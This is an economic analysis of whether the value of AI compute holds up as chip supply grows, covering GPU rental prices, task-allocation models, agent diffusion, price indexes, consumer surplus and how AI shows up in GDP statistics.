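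The size of the problem depends on the number of chips. OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of the total implies that the world had roughly 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that there are about 30 million human software engineers. The table assumes that every chip does software engineering and replaces one engineer, and that an engineer's work is initially worth $250,000 a year. The elasticity is the price elasticity of demand for engineering work.

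| H100-equivalents | Value of each per year at an elasticity of 1 | At an elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | $167,000 | $204,000 |
| 45 million | $100,000 | $158,000 |
| 135 million | $45,000 | $107,000 |
| 405 million | $17,000 | $66,000 |

Renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour costs about $24,000 a year. Rents could therefore rise several-fold, as Patel predicts, even if engineers' pay fell sharply. But each row has three times the compute of the one before, which is about a year's growth at Patel's rate. At an elasticity of 1, the value of a chip would drop below the October rent after compute tripled three times. The decline would be slower if AI could spread into many other occupations, and faster if each chip worked around the clock and did the work of four people.

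As long as chips are scarce, competition between model makers moves profit from AI labs to chip owners. Several readers argued that competition would stop anyone from charging an engineer's wage for a chip. A chip may do $250,000 of work, but if rival labs and free open models offer the same work, customers will pay only what the next-best supplier charges. This is a stronger objection to high margins for labs than to high rents, because open models run on chips too, and demand for those models helped push up rents in late 2025.

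Expensive chips could even favor the best models. Suppose a job takes a weak model three chip-hours and a strong model one. The strong model saves $5 of compute if chips rent for $2.50 an hour and $40 if they rent for $20, so its maker can charge much more for it when chips are expensive. One reader doubted that the best models are the most economical, since many open models are smaller and cheaper to run. Another replied that for some tasks a thousand copies of the open model GLM-5.5 would fail where ten copies of Fable would succeed.

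Physical bottlenecks, such as testing a new drug on patients, limit the argument further. A chip can earn a researcher's full pay only if the whole job can be done on a computer, so software engineering is the most favorable example Patel could have chosen.

Patel also expects low-value uses, such as short AI-generated videos, to become unaffordable. This doesn't follow from higher rents alone, because at the rate of cost decline Roodman found, less than a year of progress would offset a tenfold increase in rent.

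### SpaceX's price cuts in November 2026

Parekh, quoting The Information, reports that SemiAnalysis told its clients on November 24 that it was seeing "signs of a broader pricing cooldown". The fullest public account of the note comes from the Chinese news agency Cailianshe, reposted by SpaceX资讯 (2026) in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. SpaceX had cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what Anthropic and Google already paid for large clusters. It was also looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic had been leasing.

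Headlines about Anthropic returning chips overstate what is known. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reports that Anthropic will not renew its lease on 50,000 H200s, while IT之家 says only that it may not. The chips would become available in early 2027. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX are due to reach $3.1 billion a month in December. An Anthropic executive told analysts in November that the company's SpaceX leases would not run past the middle of 2027, but Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, says Anthropic told him it would probably rent much more.

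Musk also disputes that rents are falling overall. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he says clusters of up to about 5,000 chips have become cheaper, tightly connected clusters have become more expensive, and SpaceX's average rental price is rising. He has an interest in saying so, but his account is consistent with the client note, which covers small clusters and older chips.

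Ornn's index of completed rentals had also fallen from its peaks. The peak prices below are calculated from the reported declines.

| Chip | September 7 | Autumn peak | November 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $4.56 | about $7.80 | $6.53 |
| B200 | $6.75 | about $9.90 | $9.07 |
| B300 | not reported | about $14.30 | $10.87 |

Even after the decline, H200 rents were 43% higher than in early September and B200 rents 34% higher. But SpaceX was offering the H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the current price, so it apparently expected rents to keep falling. SemiAnalysis does not think the market has peaked. It assumes a rent of about $12 an hour for the GB300, close to SpaceX's new prices, and expects new Blackwell clusters to remain profitable.

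More supply explains part of the fall in rental prices. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang" of chips. New American rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which leaves more for everyone else. JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. If rents fall because supply grows while demand stays the same, that is a direct sign of diminishing returns.

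Demand had also weakened. Businesses on Ramp's platform increased their token spending by 42% in July, but only by 1.5% over August and September combined and 1.65% in October. Growth then picked up, and spending in the week to November 15 was 12% higher than a month earlier. Because supply and demand were both changing, the drop in rents can't be used to estimate the exponent.

Between late August and late November, B200 rents rose 48% while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. Renting a B200 for an hour cost the same as 4.2 million of those tokens in August and 12 million in November. Either each chip was producing almost three times as many tokens, or companies that rent chips to sell tokens were keeping less of the revenue.

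### What a rise in rents implies about returns

H100 contract prices rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. At Epoch AI's growth rate, inference capacity grew about 1.67-fold in those five months. Under the rent formula, a range of exponents can fit the price rise, but a lower exponent requires more growth in A to raise the rent despite the extra chips.

| Returns exponent | Growth in A needed for the 38% rise | Change in rent if compute then grew tenfold and A stayed fixed |
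|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | none |
| 0.8 | 53% | −37% |
| 0.5 | 78% | −68% |
| 0.2 | 108% | −84% |

All four rows are plausible. Anthropic's revenue run rate alone went from $9 billion to over $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so demand at a given price could easily have doubled. Delays to new clusters may have caused some of the rise in rental prices, which would reduce the growth in A that each row requires.

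The rise in rents is therefore good evidence that chips were scarce relative to demand in early 2026. But rents could have risen this much whether having ten times as much compute would leave them unchanged or cut them by more than four fifths, so the rise isn't evidence of constant returns.

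## Do new capabilities open valuable tasks faster than compute fills the old ones?

An extra chip can become more valuable while the number of chips grows, but only if people keep finding valuable new work for AI. Some of that work comes from customers who adopt existing models late, and some from new models that can do things earlier ones couldn't. A simple economic model shows how much new work is needed.

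### Filling tasks from the top

Suppose there are four kinds of work for AI. Each can use a limited amount of compute, and buyers start with the kind worth the most per unit of compute.

| Work | Compute it can absorb | Value per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent software repairs | 10 | $100 |
| Routine programming | 30 | $50 |
| Answering customers' questions | 100 | $20 |
| Summarizing old documents | 1,000 | $5 |

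With 40 units of compute, buyers do all the repairs and all the routine programming, and the last unit is worth $50. If compute triples to 120 units, the extra 80 all go to answering customers, so the last unit is worth only $20. Total value rises 1.6-fold, from $2,500 to $4,100.

Now suppose a better model arrives in the same year and can complete whole software projects, worth $80 per unit of compute. The effect depends on how many such projects there are.

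| Compute the new projects can absorb | Value of the last unit | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $4,100 |
| 40 | $20 | $6,500 |
| 80 | $50 | $8,900 |
| 150 | $80 | $9,800 |

The last unit of compute is still worth its original $50 only if the new projects use at least the 80 units that buyers added. If they use 40, total value still grows 2.6-fold, so AI companies could report excellent growth even though the next unit would be worth 60% less than before.

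The requirement also gets harder to meet, because each batch of new work has to be three times as large as the last. The next tripling of compute adds 240 units, and the one after adds 720. If the amount of work at every level of value instead doubles each year while compute triples, the value of the next unit falls by 31% a year when the price elasticity of demand is 1.1, and by 18% when it is 2.

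Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* distinguishes two ways that technology raises productivity, by making existing tasks cheaper and by creating new ones. The two have very different effects in this model. If a better AI model did all four original kinds of work with half the compute, each kind would be worth twice as much per unit of compute but use half as many units. With 40 units of compute, the last unit would then be worth $40 instead of $50, because buyers would already have moved on to the customers' questions. Efficiency raises the value of the last unit only when there is plenty of work just below the margin, which is the Jevons condition again.

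Buyers do seem to rank their tasks roughly like this. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) compared the choice of model with the US wage for similar work. For every extra $10 in hourly wage, the share of conversations that used Opus, then its most capable class of model, rose by 1.5 percentage points in the Claude app and by 2.8 points among developers, who pay by the token.

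### Waves of AI products

You and Bye suggest that AI revenue may be growing through stacked S-curves. A new product spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off once most of the people who want it have it. If a bigger product takes off before the last one levels off, total revenue can look like one smooth exponential.

They identify two large jumps so far. The first came from ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-3 had been a niche product, and OpenAI earned only $28 million in 2022, including ChatGPT's first month. Its revenue then grew more than tenfold in 2023 and threefold in 2024. The second jump came from coding agents, which seem to have passed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in the first part of 2026 it was growing at a rate of 7.5-fold a year.

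Chip rents fell between the two waves and rose as coding agents took off, which is what the task model would predict. But hardware costs and construction delays also affected rents, so two waves are weak evidence for the model. Rents fell while AI revenue was at least tripling every year, so revenue can evidently grow rapidly even as the value of an additional chip falls.

Waves are also easy to find after the fact. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* counts three turning points instead of two, adding OpenAI's o1, the model that introduced long reasoning. That would help explain why growth sped up in 2025, before Opus 4.5. But if we can add a wave wherever revenue accelerates, we can't use the theory to predict when the next one will come.

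The size of the next wave matters as much as its date. ChatGPT and Opus 4.5 came out three years apart. If waves kept coming every three years and each leveled off before the next, threefold annual growth would require every wave to be 27 times as large as the one before it. You and Bye name agents that can take on large projects and agents that automate office work outside programming as two thresholds that might come next. They also think the coding surge could slow within months, as the ChatGPT surge did. The two companies' revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, and OpenAI's run rate hardly changed in the autumn.

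### Progress and diffusion

You and Bye separate revenue that comes from better models from revenue that comes from diffusion, the gradual spread of a product to more users and uses. In the task model, progress adds new tasks to the table, while diffusion is buyers discovering tasks that were already there. Progress can keep adding revenue as long as models improve, but diffusion slows a lot after a few years. They think both have been important since 2022, and that the open question is whether each new level of capability starts its own adoption curve or demand for frontier AI as a whole levels off.

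The best data on this come from Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared how far three groups had moved from ChatGPT to Codex by June 11, 2026.

| Group | Share of active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
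| People with business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI employees | almost all | 99.8% |

Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the models can do, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. The gaps in the table therefore mostly reflect diffusion that hasn't happened yet.

New uses of AI can spread quickly. In January 2026, OpenAI's engineers already did more than half of their AI use through Codex, while its lawyers and recruiters hardly used it. In departments like these, Codex's share rose to about 20% by early April and 75% within another month, helped by training sessions and an internal push. However, OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and don't pay, so they can keep using Codex until another token is worth almost nothing to them. A paying customer would stop well before that.

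There are signs of progress in the same data. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request for a task of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Some of this rise is people learning to ask for more, and the figures include requests that the agents didn't complete. But a twelvefold rise in five months seems unlikely if the agents had kept failing.

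The speed of diffusion also affects the financing loop. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam in the US until 1920, according to Inference Magazine. Factory owners at first swapped a steam engine for a large electric motor, and the bigger gains came after they rebuilt their plants around small motors. If use rises tenfold, it grows about 115% a year over three years but 6% a year over forty. Companies that triple their compute every year need the faster growth. Johnston and colleagues think agents could spread faster than electricity did because trying a new way of working with software is cheap.

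### How much of the work is coding?

People still use agents mostly for programming and closely related work. In all three groups of Codex users, the most common requests were for writing, understanding, testing and running software. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations in the Claude app in February 2026. The ten most common tasks there fell from 24% of conversations to 19% in three months, partly because programmers were moving to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In developer traffic, which includes Claude Code, the share of the ten most common tasks rose from 28% in August 2025 to 33%.

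On ChatGPT, by contrast, programming accounts for only 4.2% of messages, and work of any kind fell from 47% of use to 27% in a year, according to Gizmodo's report on a 2025 OpenAI study. But tokens track compute more closely than messages do, and the few people who use agents account for a far larger share of tokens than of users.

Agents are now spreading beyond engineering. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, between February and the summer of 2026 the number of business users of Codex grew 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing, compared with fivefold in engineering. The departments that grew fastest started with very few users. The Next Web reports that non-developers were still only about 20% of Codex's five million weekly users. The average lawyer with a business account produced 1.9% of their tokens in Codex, compared with 26.8%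 for the average engineer.

New work in the Claude app seems less valuable than the old. Anthropic values a task at the average US wage of the people who do it. By that measure, the average value of tasks in the app fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour between November 2025 and February 2026, as newcomers asked about sports results, products to buy and home repairs. Early users had started with high-value work, which fits the task model's assumption that the most valuable tasks come first. The decline is small, and part of it only reflects coding work moving out of the app.

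Almost every task in that February sample had also appeared in an earlier sample, even though Opus 4.5 had been out for three months. So the surge in coding agents came from doing far more of a familiar kind of work. The categories are too broad to show much more, since fixing one line of code and building an entire application can both count as programming.

Wages also differ from value per unit of compute, which decides where the next chip goes. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that better-paid work uses more tokens. Marketing managers earn about 2.2 times as much per hour as editors, and conversations about their kind of work used about 2.5 times as many tokens. If the value of a conversation rises in proportion to the wage, the marketing work is worth slightly less per token than the editing work.

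The pattern has big exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. Work like that would rank at the top in value per unit of compute, but it would use very few chips, so it does little to support the value of an additional chip. Building applications, which takes more than three times as many tokens as a typical conversation, does much more to support that value.

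Anthropic is an example of a company where agents have reached every department. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts, but people's attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote. More agents would add less there unless someone found a faster way to check their work.

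### Signs of saturation

Some customers already seem to have more capability than they want to pay for. The Next Web reports that corporate customers became more cautious during 2026 and moved tasks to cheaper Chinese models. Six leading Chinese companies together still earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But their share of the work could be much larger. If their tokens cost a tenth as much, they would be selling about as many as OpenAI and Anthropic.

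Moving a task to a cheaper model usually frees compute as well as money, since cheaper models tend to be smaller. In the task model, this is equivalent to a gain in efficiency, because the same work gets done with less compute. The switch lowers the value of the last unit of compute unless there is enough other work of similar value to use what was freed.

Anthropic's most expensive model, Fable 5, is a more direct test. If it had opened up many valuable tasks, customers should have moved their spending to it. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) quotes Ramp's figures for July 2026, when Fable 5 received 8.0% of businesses' spending on Anthropic's models and the older, cheaper Opus 4.8 received 28.0%. Because Fable 5 costs more per token, its share of usage was even smaller.

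Five versions of Opus together took about 41% of these businesses' spending, while Haiku 4.5, the small model on the list, took 1%, so the businesses were not looking for the cheapest option either. The listed models add up to only 63%, so all of these shares could be somewhat higher. The most likely explanation is that most business tasks in mid-2026 were worth paying for a very good model but not the best one. That is evidence against the idea that every step up in capability creates its own wave of valuable tasks, at least at the price Anthropic was charging.

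AI's effect on profits is also lagging. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all. That share had not grown, though spending on AI rose enormously over the same period. If most companies can't see a benefit in their profits, some will eventually cut back on spending.

The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. Competition can pass a company's gains from AI on to its customers, so AI can be valuable without changing profits. The typical company in a survey also contributes little to AI revenue, since a few heavy users provide most of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. Their decisions will affect the value of the next chip much more than the typical company's, though they too were cutting back in August.

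### More agents than office workers

People will soon have to find much more work for AI to do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that chips' capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing speed rose 2.6-fold.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run. High-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips the projected memory shipments would supply, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

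The number of agents the chips could run depends mostly on the model. The chips could run 30 to 60 million copies of Fable 5 at once, or up to about 170 million agents on other leading models. Because agents can run around the clock, every day, this full range equals the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents and match the hours of 8 billion employees.

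These figures assume that every chip runs agents, but much of the compute will go to training, research and free users. Li and Bye assume that 20% of the compute serves paying customers. At that share, the agents would work as many hours as 28 to 140 million full-time employees.

The median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026, or about 0.3 hours for each hour of an eight-hour day. If all 100 million US knowledge workers used agents that much, they would absorb the low end of the range. Absorbing the high end would take about four and a half times as much use, which is still well below the six-to-one ratio at Anthropic. Measured in hours, then, the paid supply is not absurdly large, especially since other countries have knowledge workers too.

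Paying for it looks harder. Li and Bye calculate that those agents would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If US employers were the only customers, they would pay $26,000 to $53,000 a year per knowledge worker. Even if revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, which Li and Bye describe as the recent rate, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The chips would then earn 19% to 38% of the revenue calculated at current prices.

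Part of that shortfall already exists. SemiAnalysis estimates that a gigawatt serving only paying customers would earn over $100 billion a year. If only a fifth of it served them, it would earn about $20 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly half of that per gigawatt. Delays in building data centers would also spread the new supply over a longer period. Even so, the value of an hour of agent work would probably have to fall, or the agents would have to get much better at the work employers pay most for.

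One reader of the estimate objected that AI prices have been falling by about half every quarter, so current prices are a poor guide to 2027. If cheaper computation is driving those price cuts, each chip will also run more agents, and it will be harder to find enough work for them. At Roodman's rate of 47% a quarter, the price of a given task would fall by about 96% over five more quarters, and buyers would need to want 24 times as many tasks to keep revenue per chip the same.

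Li and Bye count hours but not quality, and they leave open whether demand will grow fast enough to avoid a glut. An agent that can replace an employee is worth far more per hour than one whose work an employee has to check and redo. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its office, and none met the standard it sets for its employees.

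## Can real output per unit of compute rise while revenue per unit falls?

Suppose an AI chip drafts 10,000 simple contracts a month, which sell for 20 cents each. Better software then triples the number the chip can draft, and competition cuts the price to 4 cents.

| Per chip per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts drafted | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Price of a contract | 20 cents | 4 cents |
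| Revenue | $2,000 | $1,200 |
| Output valued at the original price | $2,000 | $6,000 |

Revenue per chip falls by 40%, while real output, which economists measure by holding prices fixed, triples.

Most of the benefit goes to buyers. They save 16 cents on each of the 10,000 contracts they were already buying, or $1,600. They also buy 20,000 contracts that weren't worth 20 cents to them. If those are worth 12 cents on average, buyers gain 8 cents on each, which is another $1,600. Buyers are therefore $3,200 a month better off, while the chip's revenue falls by $800.

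Real output also differs from value. The 20,000 extra contracts count as $4,000 of output at the original price, but they are worth only $2,400 to their buyers.

SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* gives the more extreme example of a basic will, whose price fell from $400 to $150 over 30 years and which AI can now cut to about 50 cents. At that price, AI companies would have to sell 300 times as many wills to earn what lawyers earned at $150, and most people need only one. A seller could keep charging $150 only if it had enough market power to keep rivals out. In that case, better software would raise revenue per chip along with output.

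Early US data suggest that buyers get some of the savings. Highfill and Samuels (2026) found in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* that greater use of AI goes with lower prices for an industry's customers, partly because of lower labor and materials costs. Other differences between industries could explain some of this link.

### Spending, compute and quality-adjusted output

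Korinek and McKelvey found a similar divergence across the whole US AI industry.

| Growth over the previous year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 2.45 times | 2.42 times |
| Physical compute | 3.12 times | 3.14 times |
| Quality-adjusted output of inference | 39 times | 39 times |
| Quality-adjusted output of training and research | 8.8 times | 8.9 times |
| Total quality-adjusted output | 24 times | 24 times |

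Spending per unit of compute fell by about 22% a year, while quality-adjusted output per unit rose more than sevenfold. Korinek and McKelvey, in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, attribute the growth in output to new data centers, more efficient chips and better algorithms, with algorithms contributing the most.

The spending estimate starts with the electricity that AI data centers use. Combining this with each chip type's power draw and share of the total stock gives the hours each type ran, which are then multiplied by its rent. The rent is the lowest contract rate available for each type and stays the same in every year.

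With fixed rents, spending per unit of compute can change only when the mix of chips changes, so the 22% decline reflects newer chips that do more computation per dollar of rent. Neither the decline nor the returns exponent of just under 0.8 that these figures imply indicates whether customers valued an additional hour on the same chip less in 2025 than in 2023. Published H100 rents roughly halved between 2023 and mid-2025. If all rents had halved, spending would have tripled over the two years instead of growing sixfold, and the exponent would be about 0.5.

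Converting spending into real output requires a price index. For inference, Korinek and McKelvey used OpenRouter prices from Demirer and colleagues, who sorted models into tiers by performance and recorded the cheapest model in each tier every week. Korinek and McKelvey compared each tier's price with its price the month before and combined the changes into one index. A new tier enters the index only in the month after its first model appears, so an expensive new model doesn't register as a price increase. By this index, a dollar buys about 35 times as many tokens each year as the year before.

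Because answers also get about 2.2 times as long each year, that is only about 16 times as many answers, close to the 13-fold yearly fall in price that Epoch AI reports. A Federal Reserve (2026) note points out that tokens per task can also fall, because a more capable model may cost more per token but use fewer of them.

### Does a better benchmark score mean more valuable work?

The index treats 16 times as many answers of a given quality as 16 times as much output. Statisticians already adjust computer prices in a similar way. By the official US measure, the price of a computer with the features of a standard 2005 machine had fallen by three quarters by 2018. But few people in 2018 would have wanted that machine, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) notes. More speed and power may be worth a lot up to some point and much less after it.

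The index also follows the cheapest model in each tier, which many buyers don't use. At the index's rate of decline, the price per token would fall by more than 80% in six months. But Fortune (2026) reported that the price American businesses paid fell by 41% between March and September 2026.

However, the index could understate the gains in one respect. A new tier enters without affecting the index, so the index leaves out what buyers gain when a model can do something for the first time. Korinek and McKelvey cite mobile phones, which US statisticians were slow to include in their price index. The economist Jerry Hausman calculated that this omission caused the index to overstate telecommunications inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year.

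In *Is Software Eating the World?*, a draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the price of AI relative to the frontier model's capability. They collected the launch prices of 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026 and divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. When estimating the trend, they gave less weight to six models with unusually high launch prices and left out two outliers, one of them DeepSeek's very cheap R1.

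By this method the price of AI fell by 38.5% a year, so each year a dollar bought about 1.6 times as much as the year before, instead of 16 times. The table applies both price indexes to Korinek and McKelvey's figures for spending and compute.

| Price index | Yearly fall in price | Yearly change in inference output per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | 12-fold rise |
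| Bontadini and colleagues, central estimate | 38.5% | 26% rise |
| Bontadini and colleagues, top of the 95% interval | 56% | 78% rise |
| Bontadini and colleagues, bottom of the 95% interval | 14% | 10% fall |

Korinek and McKelvey follow the price of a fixed ability as it becomes old and cheap, whereas Bontadini and colleagues follow the price of the newest models. The newest models' price is closer to what buyers at the frontier pay, but the quality adjustment is seriously flawed because it divides by a score on Epoch AI's scale, whose zero point is arbitrary. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a GPT-5 token counts as about 15% more output than a Claude 3.5 Sonnet token. If the zero point were 100 points higher, the same models would score about 30 and 50, and the GPT-5 token would count as 67% more.

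Bontadini and colleagues call their index a proof of concept, and neither index measures economic value. The two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's scale were among those that failed when Epoch AI tested models on its own office work.

### What AI is worth to its users

Economists can avoid benchmarks by asking people how much money they would accept to go without AI. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered each survey respondent one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random, to give up all AI tools for a month. They used the share of people who accepted each amount to estimate the average compensation that users would need.

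| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compensation for a month without AI | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The average is much higher than the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. Since 12% of people in the 2026 survey refused even $500, the totals are probably too low. But the offers were hypothetical, and people may not know what they would really accept.

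In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen estimates the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, up 58% in a year. All of the increase since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly, even though the models kept improving. New users may value AI less than early ones.

A 58% rise in surplus is far smaller than the 24-fold yearly growth in Korinek and McKelvey's index, and well below the growth in compute. If the compute behind American consumers' chatbots tripled over the year, as total compute did in earlier years, surplus per unit of compute roughly halved. The true decline was probably smaller, because much of the new compute went to coding agents and other business uses. Benchmark-based indexes probably overstate the value of AI to ordinary users by a wide margin. The surveys don't cover its value to businesses, so they can't show whether the indexes overstate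 that too.

Sellers receive only a small part of this value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a mid-2025 forecast of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue from chatbots that year, which is about an eighth of the surplus of American consumers alone. They also cite Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept only about 3% of the social gains from major technological advances in the late twentieth century.

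### AI in the national accounts

*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) notes that the US national accounts have no line for AI. Most AI output is an intermediate good, which businesses use up in making something else. GDP includes only final products, to avoid counting the same value twice. When a law firm spends $1,000 on tokens to advise a family, GDP includes the family's legal bill but does not count the tokens separately.

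Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI software and services earned $72 billion worldwide in 2025. About $53 billion came from model access, developer tools and cloud computing, which are sold almost entirely to businesses. The other $19 billion came from applications such as chatbots and coding assistants, and businesses bought some of those too.

When a company replaces a service it buys with cheaper AI, GDP doesn't change if the company's own sales stay the same. SemiAnalysis describes a company that stops buying a $10,000 human-resources service and does the work itself with $10 of tokens, and concludes that GDP falls by $9,990. But the service was an intermediate good, so its supplier loses $10,000 of income, the company gains $9,990 of profit, and the AI seller gets the remaining $10.

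A will is different because a household buys it as a final product. If a family replaces a $150 will with 50 cents of tokens, GDP in current dollars falls by $149.50. Real GDP should stay the same, but only if statisticians record the fall in price. They have no standard unit of legal work to count. SemiAnalysis notes that the official price index for legal services has risen 4.6-fold since 1987, even though basic wills have become cheaper.

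Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP" by treating all AI activity as a separate economy that imports electricity and labor and exports answers. It came to about $251 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US airlines. If the quality improvements they measured passed directly into final products, they would have added about 2 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They present these figures as upper bounds because nobody knows how much final output the extra inference produces.

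Even perfect price data would not make real GDP a reliable guide to the benefits of AI. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains that statisticians weight the growth of each product by its share of spending:

real growth = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

For example, if AI services made up 0.5% of spending, a 10% increase in their output would add 0.05 percentage points to growth. If prices then fell so fast that their share of spending dropped to 0.1%, another 10% increase would add only 0.01 points. The supply of a product can therefore become almost unlimited while barely affecting measured growth.

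New products can even lower the growth rate. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and the quantity of food grows by 5% a year. Then people invent string quartets, whose supply grows by 1% a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend a larger share of their money on music, and real growth falls toward 1%, even though they have as much food as they would have had without the quartets.

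Cloud computing causes a different problem because a company that buys its own AI servers records an investment, while a company that rents the same capacity usually records an expense. Bontadini and colleagues show that AI's share of income therefore looks too small in the industries that use it and too large in the industry that supplies it. The errors roughly cancel for the whole economy, unless suppliers earn unusually high profits. Compute's share of income in the whole economy is therefore a better guide than its share in a single industry to whether AI is taking over more tasks.

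US GDP also leaves out most of what Nvidia contributes. In an example from Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), foreign contractors make a chip for $10,000, Nvidia sells it abroad for $40,000, and an American data center buys the finished server for $50,000. Statisticians subtract the $50,000 as an import but never record Nvidia's $30,000 margin as an export. Epoch AI estimates this reduced measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year.

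### When AI lowers the wage it competes with

Many estimates of potential AI revenue start from what people are paid for the same work. SemiAnalysis, for example, identifies tasks with about $1.5 trillion in labor costs that current AI could plausibly augment or automate. It describes this as exposed labor, not as a forecast of lost jobs or missing output, and the figure isn't a forecast of AI revenue either. If AI did all of this work and providers charged a tenth of the current labor cost, revenue would be $150 billion, unless buyers wanted more of the work at that price.

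A human wage limits what AI can charge while AI is scarce. Once AI is plentiful, the limit also works in reverse. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, derives a ceiling on pay for work that AI can do equally well:

hourly wage ≤ compute needed to replace an hour of work × rent of that compute

This is the same limit on wages that Restrepo found. Zhu uses the example of a junior paralegal who extracts clauses, compares contracts with templates and writes summaries. If replacing an hour of that work takes one H100-hour at $2, employers won't pay a person more than $2 an hour for it. Zhu's wage ceilings range from $1 to $10 an hour for work that needs a frontier model, and from 5 to 20 cents an hour for work that a small model can do. These estimates depend on rough guesses about how much compute each kind of work needs. The ceilings would be higher if the model's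 owner charged a large margin on top of the cost of compute.

The formula also gives the most that an hour of compute can earn, which is the hourly wage (say, $40 for a paralegal) divided by the hours of compute needed to replace an hour of work.

| | Wage | Chip-hours to replace an hour of work | Most a chip can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is scarce | $40 | 2 | $20 |
| AI becomes four times as efficient | $40 | 0.5 | $80 |
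| AI becomes plentiful and the wage falls by 90% | $4 | 0.5 | $8 |

Each chip does four times as much work in the last row as in the first but brings in 60% less revenue. A forecast that kept the wage at $40 would put revenue at ten times the actual figure.

In practice, few paralegals would work for $4. Most would move to jobs that AI can't do, and competition among AI companies would set the price of the work. Either way, the old wage of $40 would no longer be a useful guide to what AI can earn.

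Korinek and McKelvey suggest that AI prices could stop falling, or even rise, once AI can do most kinds of work. Buyers would then compare its price with human wages instead of the price of older AI models. Revenue and GDP might then reflect real output much more directly. This could happen while compute is scarce, but as companies add compute, they would also put downward pressure on the wages that support the higher price. The price would stay high for longer if companies could keep moving compute into work that was still scarce.

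### Which measure matters for which question?

Whether AI can pay for its own expansion depends on revenue relative to the price of chips. The chip that drafts contracts earns 40% less than before. If the price of the same computing power also fell by 40%, each dollar of hardware would earn as much as before. At the historical rate of improvement in AI chips, a price drop of that size takes about two years. If the price of contracts fell by four fifths within one year, revenue per dollar of hardware would be about 22% lower. The $3,200 that buyers gain would not help, because the company can't spend it on chips.

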